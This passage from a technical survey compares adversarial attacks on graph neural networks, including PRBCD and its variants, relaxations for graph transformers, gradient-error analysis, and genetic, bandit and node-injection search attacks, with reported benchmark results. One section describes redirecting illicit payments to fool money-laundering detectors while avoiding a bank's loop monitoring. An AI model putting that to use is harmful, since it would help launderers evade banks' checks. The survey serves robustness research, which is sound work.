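| ogbn-arxiv | 10 million | 0.07% | 4.29 GB | 1.55 s |

Geisler and colleagues ran the attack for 500 rounds, using the last 100 for fine-tuning. On Cora-ML, it examines most pairs many times. On ogbn-arxiv, it would reach at most 28% of the pairs even if each of the first 400 rounds replaced the whole block. They argue that an effective attack doesn't need to test every edge. On small graphs, PRBCD matched PGD over a wide range of block sizes. Block size made more difference on larger graphs, although more rounds could make up for a small block.

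PRBCD's strength on a large graph depends on its settings, which vary between papers. When *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) applied PRBCD to ogbn-arxiv, the block held one million candidate node pairs, and the attack ran for 200 rounds, followed by 50 more on the best block it had found. At these settings, the attack considers at most 1.4% of the graph's node pairs.

Geisler and colleagues also designed a greedy variant, GRBCD. It divides the budget across the rounds, draws a new block in each, and immediately makes the flips with the largest gradients in that block. With a budget of one million flips and 500 rounds, it would make 2,000 flips per round. It has no step size to tune and doesn't need a block larger than the whole budget. Like other greedy attacks, though, it rarely reverses a flip.

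With the 10% budget on Cora-ML, a GCN kept 62.2% accuracy after GRBCD and 64.5% after PRBCD. Both attacks were slightly stronger than their full-matrix counterparts in the last table, so using random blocks did not weaken them on this small graph. GRBCD was the stronger of the two on the GCN, but PRBCD was stronger when Geisler and colleagues applied the flips found on the GCN to a model that filters its adjacency matrix as a defence. That model's accuracy was 75.5% with the flips from GRBCD and 72.4% with those from PRBCD.

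Using less memory made it possible to attack much larger graphs. The largest global attack was on a network of 2.4 million Amazon products. Changing about 2% of its edges, more than a million flips, reduced the accuracy of a GCN to below 60%, which is about what a model that ignores the edges achieves. For targeted attacks, Geisler and colleagues used graphs as large as a citation network of 111 million papers. A standard GNN was impractical at that size, so they attacked PPRGo, a model that replaces repeated rounds of averaging with a single weighted sum over the most relevant nodes. They derived a formula for updating these weights after a change to the target's links, and the attack fitted in 11 gigabytes of memory.

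PRBCD also did well in targeted attacks on small graphs. On Cora-ML, it was slightly stronger than Nettack against every model tested. The PRBCD paper attributes this to Nettack using a simplified substitute model, whereas PRBCD differentiates through the victim model itself. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) extends PRBCD to poisoning, where working in blocks saves memory in the same way.

### LRBCD: adding a limit for each node

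PRBCD's projection has to satisfy only one limit, so one number λ is enough. A local budget for every node creates thousands of limits, which overlap because each flip counts against both of its endpoints. Finding the closest valid set of values is then hard, so LRBCD solves an easier problem instead. Gosch and colleagues treat the choice of flips as a knapsack problem with many weight limits and solve it approximately by accepting flips in order of value. During the optimisation, a flip can also use part of the remaining budget. At the end, each flip counts as one and the attack accepts or rejects it whole, so LRBCD needs no random sampling.

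The shortcut is fast but can miss the best combination. Suppose nodes a, b, c and d can each take one flip and the global budget is two:

| Flip | Value | Greedy decision |
|---|---|---|
| a–b | 0.9 | accept |
| a–c | 0.8 | reject, since a has no budget left |
| b–d | 0.4 | reject, since b has no budget left |
| c–d | 0.1 | accept |

The accepted flips have a total value of 1.0, but choosing a–c and b–d instead would have given 1.2 and stayed within the budget. In return, each projection takes little more time than sorting the block, and memory use is of the same order as PRBCD's.

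Local budgets matter less when the global budget is small. On Cora-ML with a global budget of 10%, a GCN kept 59.2% accuracy under LRBCD, which enforces local budgets, and 57.4% under PRBCD, which does not. This gap of 1.8 points grew to more than ten points at a global budget of 25%.

Gosch and colleagues attacked a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, on Citeseer with a 25% budget. Its accuracy was lower under LRBCD (about 29%) than under PRBCD (36%), even though LRBCD must also respect local budgets. Any attack that respects those budgets is also valid without them, so a perfect version of PRBCD could never do worse than LRBCD. The figures are averages over only three data splits and vary considerably, but they suggest that PRBCD can miss a much stronger attack that is well within its budget.

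### Models that need their own relaxation

All these methods require a model that responds smoothly to partial edges. A GCN does so without modification, but many newer models don't, so the attacker has to build a smooth substitute by hand. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) does this for five graph transformers. These models let every node use information from every other node, not just its neighbours, and they receive much of their information about the edges through extra inputs such as distances in the graph. The paper requires each substitute to give the same predictions as the original on any ordinary graph, change continuously between graphs with a usable gradient almost everywhere, and need little extra time or memory.

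Graphormer, for example, learns a separate vector for each possible degree and a separate number for each shortest-path distance. It has no vector for a node with 2.3 links, so the substitute mixes 70% of the vector for degree 2 with 30% of the vector for degree 3. A link of weight 0.01 shouldn't count as a full shortcut between two distant nodes, so Foth and colleagues give a link of weight a the length 1/a. A full link has length 1, a link of weight 0.1 has length 10, and an absent link is infinitely long. They find the shortest paths with these lengths and again interpolate between the values learned for the nearest whole-number distances.

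Another model, SAN, describes each node's position using eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix derived from the adjacency matrix. Their gradients are unreliable. An eigenvector can point in either of two opposite directions, and when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a tiny change to the graph can alter their eigenvectors drastically. Instead of differentiating through the full calculation, Foth and colleagues use an approximation for small changes. If the Laplacian changes by δL, an eigenvalue with eigenvector u changes by approximately

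δλ ≈ uᵀ (δL) u

A similar formula covers the eigenvectors. SAN also computes attention differently for linked and unlinked pairs of nodes. To make this difference gradual, the substitute adds log p to the attention score, where p is the probability that the pair is linked. This multiplies the pair's weight by p before the model rescales the weights to sum to one. The same attention change works for Polynormer, and the eigenvector approximation also works for a fourth model, GPS. The fifth model, GRIT, needs no such approximations because its inputs are random-walk probabilities, which already vary smoothly with the edge weights.

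Foth and colleagues then ran PRBCD using these substitutes. On Reddit Threads, where the task is to classify whether a small network of replies is a discussion, their attacks were much stronger than random search with the same number of model evaluations. The gradients were therefore useful even though they came from an approximation. SAN was the exception, since flips computed on an ordinary GCN did more damage to it than flips computed on its own substitute. Foth and colleagues suggest that the eigenvector approximation may add noise or make the loss harder to optimise. A poor relaxation can make a model look more robust than it is, and the attacker may only notice this by trying another attack and comparing the results.

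Some attacks require a different representation of the graph. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) attack models that look for money laundering in payment networks. Two accounts often exchange several payments, each with its own amount and time, but an adjacency matrix has only one entry for the pair. They therefore use an incidence matrix with a row for each account and a column for each payment, where the sender's entry is −1 and the receiver's is +1.

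Their attacker redirects payments instead of adding or removing them. Payment j changes its receiver with probability pⱼ, and if it does, account i is the new receiver with probability Qⱼᵢ. In the relaxed matrix, the old receiver's entry becomes 1 − pⱼ and each possible new receiver's entry becomes pⱼQⱼᵢ. If pⱼ is 0.5, the old receiver's entry is 0.5 and the entries for three possible new receivers might be 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. The projection limits the sum of the pⱼ, as in PGD.

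One graph that Heijmans and colleagues test has 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments, so a full attack would need some 400 million values. They reduce this number by sampling a subset of payments and, for each one, a subset of possible receivers. Some of their models take the minimum or maximum of the incoming messages, which has no usable gradient with respect to the edge weights. During the optimisation, they replace the maximum with a weighted log-sum-exp, a smooth function that stays close to it. For the values 1 and 3, each with a weight of one, it gives log(e¹ + e³) ≈ 3.13. They evaluate the finished attack with the exact maximum.

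An attacker can also add new goals to a relaxed attack, provided they can be expressed as a smooth loss. Heijmans and colleagues added a penalty for changing the number of two- and three-step payment loops, which a bank might monitor. On an artificial benchmark with 10% of payments redirected, a small penalty greatly reduced the change in these counts and weakened the attack by less than one percentage point.

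Another test, on simulated bank data, used a more realistic attacker who could only redirect illicit payments, and only among accounts already involved in laundering. It measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which suits rare events such as fraud. PRBCD reduced this area by up to a fifth when the attacker could redirect as many as half of the illicit payments. Random redirection did far less damage, even though it also kept the best of 50 samples. When the attacker could redirect at most 5% of illicit payments, PRBCD reduced the area by less than 5%.

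## When does the gradient point to the wrong edges?

A gradient attack ranks edge flips by the slope of a smooth loss. This ranking can be wrong because the slope may change over the course of a whole flip, and because flips may alter one another's effects. The loss may also rise while accuracy stays the same, and a good set of fractional flips may become a poor set when converted to whole ones.

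### A slope describes a tiny step

Suppose the attacker's loss depends on a single new link of weight a:

L(a) = a − 2a²

The slope at a = 0 is +1, so adding the link looks useful. The loss rises to 0.125 at a = 0.25 but then falls to −1 for a full link, which is worse for the attacker than leaving the graph unchanged.

Degree normalisation bends the loss of a GCN in a similar way. A complete new link between u and v has weight 1/√((dᵤ + 2)(dᵥ + 2)), because it raises both degrees by one. The slope at zero depends on the old degrees, which gives 1/√((dᵤ + 1)(dᵥ + 1)) and overstates the link's weight. The error is larger for nodes with few links, so it can change the order of the candidates. Take a model with one round of averaging and a target with two links. The attacker can link it to w or to x, both on a rival subject:

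| Candidate | Links before | Score | Predicted contribution | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | −4 | −1.63 | −1.15 |
| x | 7 | −7.5 | −1.53 | −1.25 |

Either link dilutes the target's existing neighbours by the same amount, so x is the better choice, but the gradient ranks w first.

The gradient through a ReLU can be zero for an edge that would change the unit's output if added. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* that ReLU(x) rises by 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, although its computed gradient at 0 is 0. In a GCN, a hidden unit with an input of −0.1 outputs 0, and slightly increasing an edge's weight leaves the output at 0. If adding the whole edge raises the input by 0.5, the unit outputs 0.4.

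One remedy is to average the slope over the whole flip. In 2022, Liu and colleagues built this into AtkSE, a grey-box poisoning attack that makes one flip at a time. It relies on a basic fact of calculus:

∫₀¹ (∂L/∂Aᵤᵥ) dAᵤᵥ = L(Aᵤᵥ = 1) − L(Aᵤᵥ = 0)

The right-hand side is the exact effect of adding the link when the model is held fixed. AtkSE approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. For the toy function, this average is −1.4 and the true change is −1, so the estimate is rough but has the right sign.

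Doing this for every pair of nodes would be too slow, so AtkSE first picks the 64 flips with the steepest ordinary slopes. It processes them in batches of 16, which takes 20 gradient calculations. An attacker could instead try all 64 flips, which would take 64 ordinary runs of the model. Either way, the check can lower the ranking of a flip that looked better than it is, but it can't find a good flip whose ordinary slope was small or had the wrong sign, because that flip never reaches the shortlist.

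AtkSE also corrects for noise in the gradient in two ways. The gradient varies between training runs because the attacker's substitute model starts each run from different random weights. Liu and colleagues retrained theirs 500 times and recorded the gradient for two edges. The better edge averaged about 0.007 and the other about 0.004, but the ranges overlapped, so a single run could rank them in the wrong order. AtkSE therefore adds 80% of the running total from earlier flips to each new gradient. It also averages the gradient over five copies of the graph with slight random noise in the node features.

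Liu and colleagues measured how much each correction helps by removing it. They attacked four graphs with a budget of 5% of all edges, then trained two victim models, a GCN and GraphSAGE (another common GNN), on the attacked graphs. The last column averages the eight combinations of graph and victim model.

| Correction removed | Error it addresses | Average rise in the victim's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
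| Averaging the slope over the flip | Slope differs from the full effect | 0.8 points |
| Carrying over earlier gradients | Substitute models vary between training runs | 0.9 points |
| Averaging over noisy features | Gradient reacts to meaningless feature changes | 0.5 points |

The corrections help a little, but many of the individual differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Carrying over earlier gradients is less relevant to evasion attacks such as PRBCD, because an attacker with full access to a fixed model doesn't need to retrain a substitute.

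### Integrated gradients

Wu and colleagues had earlier used a different average, called integrated gradients. Researchers first used this method to explain image classifiers, by adding up gradients as a black image gradually turns into the real one. For graphs, Wu and colleagues start from an all-zeros adjacency matrix to score removals and an all-ones matrix to score additions. They then move all the entries towards the real graph at the same time and average the gradients along the way.

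This addresses the same error as AtkSE's average, but the result is no longer the exact effect of one flip, because all the other entries change too. On the path from the all-ones matrix, most of the gradients come from graphs in which nearly every pair of nodes has a partial edge. The scores still add up to the total change along the path, so edges that act together share the credit.

For one target node, Wu and colleagues checked the scores against brute force by removing each edge in turn and recording the change in the model's output. Most edges had no real importance, but the ordinary gradient assigned some importance to nearly all of them. Integrated gradients with 20 steps came close to the brute-force result.

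They then attacked 100 random nodes on each of three graphs and retrained the model afterwards. With ordinary gradients, the model still classified 4% of the targets correctly on Cora-ML, 6% on Citeseer and 4% on Polblogs, a network of US political blogs. With integrated gradients, the figures were 0%, 1% and 1%. Integrated gradients did better on all three graphs, but ordinary gradients had already succeeded against at least 94% of the targets. Because these were targeted attacks, we can learn little from them about how well either method divides a budget among hundreds of nodes.

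### Flips change one another's effects

Even an exact score for every single flip would not be enough. Consider two flips with weights a and b:

L(a, b) = a + b − 3ab

Either flip alone raises the loss by 1, but both together lower it by 1. An attacker who scores the flips separately and picks the best two does worse than with no attack.

Degree normalisation alone can make two links that each help an attacker backfire when added together. Suppose a paper v has no links and a score of +1 for its true subject, while papers w and x each have two links and a score of +1.3 for the same subject. With one round of averaging, linking v to w halves the weight of v's own score and gives w a weight of 1/√(2 × 4) = 0.35. The total falls from 1 to 0.96, which helps the attacker slightly. Linking v to x instead has the same effect. With both links, v's own weight is 1/3 and the other two have weights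 of 0.29, so the total rises to 1.08 and v's correct prediction becomes safer. The gradient doesn't reveal this, because its slope is −0.25 for each link, which suggests that adding both would lower the total.

In a two-layer GCN, flips also interact through shared neighbours. Zügner and colleagues write out the influence of node v on another node u when the model has no ReLU step. With D for a node's degree plus one, it is

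[Â²]ᵤᵥ = 1/√(DᵤDᵥ) · ( Aᵤᵥ/Dᵤ + Aᵤᵥ/Dᵥ + Σₖ AᵤₖAₖᵥ/Dₖ )

The sum runs over the two-step paths from u to v, and each path needs both of its edges. If neither u–k nor k–v exists, the product AᵤₖAₖᵥ and its slope with respect to either edge are zero, even though adding both edges would create a new path. If both edges exist, removing either one breaks the path, so adding up the two slopes counts the same damage twice. Nettack doesn't rely on slopes, but it can still miss pairs like these because it picks flips one at a time.

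Akhondzadeh and colleagues looked for cases where the gradient is misleading in a two-layer GCN on Cora-ML. For a given node, they randomly sampled pairs of edge flips involving that node and compared the loss after each flip alone with the loss after both. For each node, they found several cases in which the gradient had the wrong sign, and several in which two flips moved the loss in one direction separately and in the opposite direction together. This happened with both the tanh-margin loss and cross-entropy.

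Akhondzadeh and colleagues conclude that these cases are not rare, but their experiment doesn't measure how common they are. Each Cora-ML node has about 3.9 million possible pairs of flips, and they don't report how many they tried. They also chose flips that share a node because these are more likely to interact. A wrong sign is probably most common when the slope is close to zero, but an attack picks flips with steep slopes. The experiment would have been more informative if it had tested the flips that PRBCD chooses.

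Gradient attacks can partly correct for interactions by recalculating the gradient as they go. In the toy example, once a greedy attacker has made the first flip, the slope for the second is 1 − 3 = −2, so the attacker leaves it out. An attack that adjusts both weights together can stop at a poor solution. If a and b start equal, they rise to 1/3 each, where both slopes are zero and the loss is only 1/3. If a starts slightly higher, it keeps growing while b shrinks, and the attack reaches the best solution, which is one flip with a loss of 1. Recalculation doesn't help when two flips are useful only as a pair, because neither has a slope that would lead the attacker to try it first.

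### The wrong loss wastes flips

Even a gradient that is exact for every flip can lead the attacker to the wrong nodes, because it measures changes in the surrogate loss and not in accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) traces cross-entropy's bias towards misclassified nodes to the slope of −log p, where p is the model's probability for a node's original class. The slope has size 1/p, so it grows as p falls.

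In the paper's two-class example, removing an edge between two nodes lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.7 to 0.2 for one node and to 0.6 for the other. Cross-entropy then gives the first node three times the weight of the second, even though the first is already misclassified. This weight grows as the node's probability falls further.

Their attack, GraD, multiplies each node's gradient by p, which cancels the factor. This is the same as using p itself as the loss and trying to lower its average. With two classes and a raw-score margin m,

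p = ½ (1 + tanh(m/2))

so GraD's loss has the same shape as the tanh-margin loss and also concentrates on nodes near the decision boundary.

GraD and AtkSE come from largely the same researchers, who tested both against the same baselines. The strongest baseline was Meta-Self, a version of Metattack that uses the model's own predictions as labels for the unlabelled nodes. These are the accuracies of a GCN trained on the altered graphs, with a budget of 5% of all edges:

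| Graph | No attack | Meta-Self | AtkSE | GraD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.7% | 75.8% | 73.7% | 71.4% |
| Cora-ML | 84.0% | 76.2% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Citeseer | 69.9% | 60.4% | 59.5% | 55.8% |
| Polblogs | 95.4% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 69.5% |

GraD lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 6.3 points more than Meta-Self. On three of the four graphs, GraD's change to the loss lowered accuracy more than AtkSE's three corrections combined. GraD's advantage over Meta-Self carried over to other victim models, except against GraphSAGE on Polblogs, where accuracy was 64.1% under Meta-Self and 66.0% under GraD. AtkSE was also less effective than Meta-Self there, by 1.5 points.

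The new loss may not explain all of GraD's gain, because the two methods also compute the gradient differently. Metattack differentiates through the training process, whereas GraD takes the gradient of a model it has already trained. But the predictions on the altered graphs support the view that the loss contributes. After Meta-Self's attack, the model had very high or very low confidence in the original class of many nodes, as if the attack had targeted some nodes repeatedly and left others alone. GraD left fewer nodes at either extreme.

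Even after debiasing, the loss can favor an edge flip that causes no errors over one that does. Suppose one flip lowers the correct-class probability of ten nodes from 0.95 to 0.90, and another lowers that of a single node from 0.52 to 0.48. GraD would select the first because it reduces the sum of these probabilities by 0.5 rather than 0.04, but with two classes, only the second causes an error. PRBCD already uses the tanh-margin loss, so debiasing should help it less than it helped Metattack.

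### Turning fractions back into flips

Greedy attacks such as AtkSE and GraD always make whole flips. PGD and PRBCD have to convert their fractional solution to whole flips at the end, which can make the attack worse. For L(a) = a − 2a², the best fractional value is a = 0.25, with a loss of 0.125, but a whole flip gives a loss of −1. If the attacker makes the flip with probability 0.25, the average loss is −0.25, which is worse for the attacker than the zero loss of the unchanged graph.

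Sampling flips from a fractional solution becomes unreliable when the loss is nonlinear in the weight of a single edge, as it is under degree normalisation. Interactions between edges don't cause this problem on their own. If the attacker samples the two flips in L(a, b) = a + b − 3ab independently, each with probability 1/3, the average loss is 1/3, the same as the fractional solution's. Four samples in nine contain just one flip and have a loss of 1, so taking the best of several samples improves on the fractional solution.

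Rounding too early also erases progress. If an update raises a possible edge's value from 0 to 0.2 and the attack rounds it immediately, the value returns to 0. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) avoids this by optimising unrestricted numbers, which a sigmoid function maps to values between 0 and 1, and rounding only at the end. PGD and PRBCD also round only at the end, as do Heijmans and colleagues in their payment networks.

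Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring the relaxation error, which is the gap between the loss of the fractional solution and that of the finished attack. If the gap is large, drawing more samples or trying a greedy attack may help. A small gap means only that rounding changed the loss little, since the fractional solution may itself be poor.

### From a wrong slope to a weak attack

Gradient errors can make an attack miss more damaging edge flips, but they can't make it overstate the damage. Once the attacker has chosen whole flips, running the model on the altered graph measures its accuracy directly. This accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, however unreliable the gradients were.

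An attack can still be strong even if its gradient points to the wrong edges. PRBCD recalculates its gradient hundreds of times on a partly altered graph, so it can lower the weight of a flip that turns out badly. Many flips may also be almost equally harmful, in which case picking the second-best weakens the attack only slightly. To prove that an attack fell short, someone has to find a more damaging set of flips within the same budget. AtkSE and GraD did this for Metattack, but only in grey-box poisoning.

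Akhondzadeh and colleagues make the broader claim that relaxation leads to solutions "far from optimal". Their sampled pairs can't establish this, so the claim rests on how much further a search can lower accuracy. One of their results suggests that PRBCD's main weakness is more likely to be interactions between flips than misleading slopes for single flips. In targeted attacks, PRBCD beat EvA when the budget was one flip but lost to it with two or more. If misleading slopes were the main problem, PRBCD should also have done poorly with a budget of one.

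## What did the first search-based attacks achieve?

Search attacks on graphs are about as old as gradient attacks. In 2018, Dai and colleagues tested a genetic algorithm, a reinforcement-learning attack and the gradient attack GradArgmax against the same models. The genetic algorithm matched GradArgmax when the attacker could delete one edge near a target node, and did much better than GradArgmax when the model had to classify whole graphs.

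### A population of altered graphs

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it over several rounds. Here, each candidate is a complete altered graph. The population has 100 candidates and the search runs for 10 rounds, each with four steps:

1. Run the model on every candidate and record the loss. This is the candidate's fitness, and the attacker wants it to be high.
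2. Select candidates to produce the next population, either by taking the fittest or by drawing at random with better odds for fitter ones.
3. Cross pairs of selected candidates. The new graph keeps every edge that both have, plus a random subset of the edges that only one of them has.
4. Mutate the result. Each flipped pair (u, v) has some chance of changing one of its ends, which turns it into (u, v′) or (u′, v).

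The attack runs the model about 1,000 times per target and needs no gradients. It does need confidence scores, because with labels alone every failed candidate would have the same fitness.

Crossover doesn't help when the budget is a single edge deletion. Suppose one parent lacks edge a and the other lacks edge b. The graph produced by crossover can lack only a, only b, neither or both. The first two are copies of the parents, the third is the original graph, and the fourth exceeds the budget. New attacks can come only from mutation and the random starting population.

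### One deleted edge

For node classification, Dai and colleagues attacked a GCN on three citation graphs and on a network of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, where the model had to spot abnormal transactions. The attacker could delete one edge within two links of the target. This leaves so few options that they could also run an exhaustive attack, which tries every permitted deletion. No method can do more damage within this budget. The table gives the model's accuracy after each attack:

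| Attack | What the attacker uses | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.0% | 71.6% | 79.9% | 88.7% |
| Random deletion | nothing | 78.5% | 67.6% | 79.0% | 87.4% |
| Gradient | full access | 71.3% | 63.0% | 72.4% | 86.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | confidence scores | 71.2% | 63.7% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | labels | 71.2% | 62.7% | 72.8% | 85.4% |
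| Exhaustive search | every option | 70.7% | 62.5% | 71.8% | 85.2% |

Each citation graph had 1,000 test papers, so the genetic algorithm caused just one more misclassification on Cora than the gradient attack did. On these three graphs, every method except random deletion caused at least 87% of the greatest possible damage. The gradient attack caused 68% on the transaction network, but it fell short by only nine of the 812 test cases.

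The methods nearly tie because a budget of one flip makes the problem easy. A single flip can't interact with others, and the average Cora paper has only four links, so 1,000 runs can probably cover most of the permitted deletions. The test also excludes added edges, which make up nearly all possible flips. It therefore provides little evidence about how the methods would compare when choosing hundreds of flips from millions. Dai and colleagues note that two changes per target would lower accuracy to 60% or less, but they allowed only one because deleting two edges in such a sparse graph might change the correct label.

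### Classifying whole graphs

In their other test, the model had to count the connected parts of a graph, of which there were one, two or three. Dai and colleagues generated 15,000 random graphs for this. Since a simple program can compute the right answer, they could require every attack to leave it unchanged. The victim was structure2vec, a GNN that passes information between neighbours for a set number of steps and then pools the results for all nodes into one prediction. These are some of the accuracies:

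| Nodes per graph | Steps | No attack | Random | Gradient | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 | 2 | 93.2% | 78.7% | 69.5% | 39.9% |
| 15–20 | 5 | 99.1% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 85.9% |
| 40–50 | 2 | 92.6% | 73.6% | 73.9% | 59.5% |
| 40–50 | 5 | 97.9% | 85.7% | 75.5% | 42.5% |
| 90–100 | 2 | 94.6% | 74.5% | 72.0% | 65.5% |
| 90–100 | 5 | 98.2% | 82.8% | 68.1% | 61.1% |

The genetic algorithm was stronger than the gradient-based attack in all 12 combinations of graph size and number of steps, by 3 to 33 percentage points. In three of them, the gradient-based attack did no better than random changes.

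Dai and colleagues suggest that pooling partly explains why the gradient attack does poorly. Pooling spreads the gradient over all the nodes, so most pairs of nodes have similar gradients and the attacker can't tell which flip is best. In their illustrated examples, adding a single edge fools the model, so the gradient can fail badly even without interactions between flips. This weakness doesn't apply to node classification, where the prediction for a target node depends mainly on the edges around it.

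The genetic algorithm's lead was smaller on the largest graphs. A 100-node graph has 4,950 node pairs, compared with 190 for a 20-node graph, but the search had 1,000 runs for both.

### Learning a policy from labels

The reinforcement-learning attack, RL-S2V, trains a second GNN to choose the flips by estimating how likely each choice is to lead to a successful attack. It picks the two ends of an edge one at a time, so on Cora it scores about 5,400 options instead of 3.7 million pairs. It receives a reward only after the last flip, +1 if the model gets the target wrong and −1 if it doesn't, which can be computed from labels alone.

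The genetic algorithm has to start again for every target, but RL-S2V learns one policy from many targets and can apply it to new ones. Dai and colleagues tested the policy on 500 further Cora papers without querying the model. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 75.0%. Random deletion lowered it to 78.4% and exhaustive search to 70.8%. The policy therefore caused just over half the drop that exhaustive search did, which suggests that the GCN makes similar mistakes in different parts of the graph.

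### Attacking with fewer queries

Each query may cost a real black-box attacker money or risk detection. Wang and colleagues treat the attack as a bandit problem, a term that comes from slot machines. The attacker learns the loss only for the flips it submits, just as a gambler sees the payout only for the machine they play.

Their attack keeps a value between 0 and 1 for each possible link of the target. In each round it nudges all the values in a random direction u, turns the largest B of them into flips, and submits the altered graph. The loss L is the margin, which the attacker wants to reduce. From this one number the attacker estimates the gradient:

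ĝ = (N / δ) · L · u

N is the number of nodes and δ is the size of the nudge. The bandit attack is a gradient attack that uses queries instead of access to the model. It moves the values against the estimated gradient ĝ, projects them back into the budget and repeats. A single estimate is very noisy but takes only one query, while an older method that tests every possible link separately takes 2N queries per step, or 5,416 on Cora.

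Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee about regret, which is the total loss over T queries minus the total from submitting the best attack every time:

Reg(T) = E[ Σₜ L(sₜ) ] − T · L(s*) = O( √N · T^(3/4) )

Here sₜ is the set of flips submitted in round t and s* is the best possible set. Dividing by T gives an average regret of order √N / T^(1/4), which shrinks to zero as the number of queries grows, but very slowly. For Cora's 2,708 nodes and the default of 50 queries, the bound is about 20 if its unknown constant is one, while a margin between probabilities can only range from −1 to 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 70 billion queries. The proof also assumes a convex loss, which GNNs don't generally have. The guarantee therefore doesn't help us judge how close a 50-query attack comes to the best one.

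In experiments on citation graphs, with up to five flips and 50 queries per target, the bandit attack caused more than 80% of the chosen nodes to be misclassified. RL-S2V reached at most 80% and needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries for similar results. This comparison doesn't account for RL-S2V's ability to attack new nodes without further queries.

*Derivative-free optimization adversarial attacks for graph convolutional networks* (2021) searches more directly, over whole flips. Its attack, DFDA, stores each candidate as a short list of the nodes whose links to the target should change. With five flips on Cora, there are about 10¹⁷ such lists, whereas a vector with a yes or no for every node would have about 10⁸¹⁵ possible values, nearly all over budget. A standard optimiser then proposes three candidates in each of 100 rounds and receives only the resulting class probabilities.

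This setup makes it easy to swap one optimiser for another. On one Cora paper with five flips, four optimisers reached margins between −0.65 and −0.75, and random search reached −0.67. All five attacks succeeded, and random search matched or beat two of the more sophisticated methods. One paper is too small a sample to rank them, but the result shows why a search attack needs random search as a baseline. An attack may succeed simply because the model is easy to fool.

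For the larger tests, DFDA used an optimiser that gave good results quickly. The next table compares DFDA's success rate with that of the greedy attack Nettack against a GCN retrained on the altered graph.

| Flips per target | Cora: DFDA | Cora: Nettack | Citeseer: DFDA | Citeseer: Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.7% | 69.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 85.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| 6 | 95.3% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 68.0% |
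| 8 | 95.3% | 85.3% | 98.0% | 74.0% |

On Cora, Nettack's greedy attack did better with two flips and DFDA's search did better with four or more, as one would expect if interactions between flips matter more at larger budgets. On Citeseer, however, DFDA did better at every budget tested. DFDA also had better information, since it queried the victim model 300 times per target while Nettack used a substitute model. The results therefore don't show how much of DFDA's advantage came from searching and how much came from those queries.

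### Adding nodes is a different threat

Evolutionary methods also became popular for node injection, in which the attacker adds new nodes without changing existing edges. A fraudster who can't change other people's connections may still be able to open new accounts. The attacker chooses each new node's features as well as its links, and the budget is the number of nodes added, so the results aren't comparable with those for edge flips.

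*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) shows how much the features matter. Its attack may add one new node with one link per target. That link has to go to the target, so the attack can choose only the new node's features. On Cora, it raised a GCN's error rate from 19.8% to 63.8%, while a random new node raised it to 23.7%. In the 2018 deletion test, even exhaustive search only raised the error rate from 19.0% to 29.3%.

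*GANI* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm to choose the neighbours of each new node. It gives the new node features typical of a random class, discards possible neighbours from that class, and tests a link to each of the others separately. The best half become candidates for a search that runs for 100 rounds with a population of 40. Fitness is the number of nodes that a substitute model misclassifies. This avoids a surrogate loss, but many sets of neighbours cause exactly the same number of errors. GANI breaks these ties by preferring sets that leave existing nodes with a smaller share of neighbours from their own class.

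By adding 5% more nodes to Cora-ML, GANI reduced the accuracy of a retrained GCN from 85.4% to 80.8%. The strongest of five competing attacks reduced it to 84.2%. This comparison somewhat overstates GANI's advantage, since most of the competitors were adapted from attacks designed for other tasks.

*GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2025) attacks GNNs that use features a language model produces from each node's text. It adds a new node and uses a genetic algorithm to evolve the node's links together with the class from which it draws its features. Because this is a poisoning attack, fitness is only a proxy for the true damage. The proxy combines how much the new node changes the model's confidence in nearby predictions with how central the node is in the graph.

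Ma and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm to see which ones mattered. On WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, the largest attack reduced accuracy from 76.3% to 61.4%:

| Part removed | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.4% |
| Centrality in the fitness | 62.0% |
| Crossover | 64.4% |
| Mutation | 65.2% |
| Change in confidence in the fitness | 66.8% |

Crossover and mutation both helped, but the choice of fitness measure mattered more than either. The measure may still be improvable, because it counts any change in confidence, including one that raises the model's confidence in a correct answer.

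Ma and colleagues also report that their attack did more damage than PRBCD on all five graphs they tested. But their attack added nodes while PRBCD changed existing edges, so this isn't evidence that evolutionary search is better at choosing edge flips.

### Why gradients became the standard for edge flips

Researchers who measure robustness usually have the model's weights, so a black-box attack has no practical advantage for them. In the 2018 deletion test, a gradient-based attack did about as much damage as a search that ran the model 1,000 times. The difference in computation grows with the number of possible flips, because one gradient calculation gives a slope for every pair of nodes, while each model run in a search gives a single number for a whole set of flips.

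PGD and PRBCD then improved gradient attacks further, while genetic algorithms for edge flips received much less attention. Akhondzadeh and colleagues write that search attacks were "promptly forgotten", and their re-implementation of the 2018 algorithm was far weaker than PRBCD.

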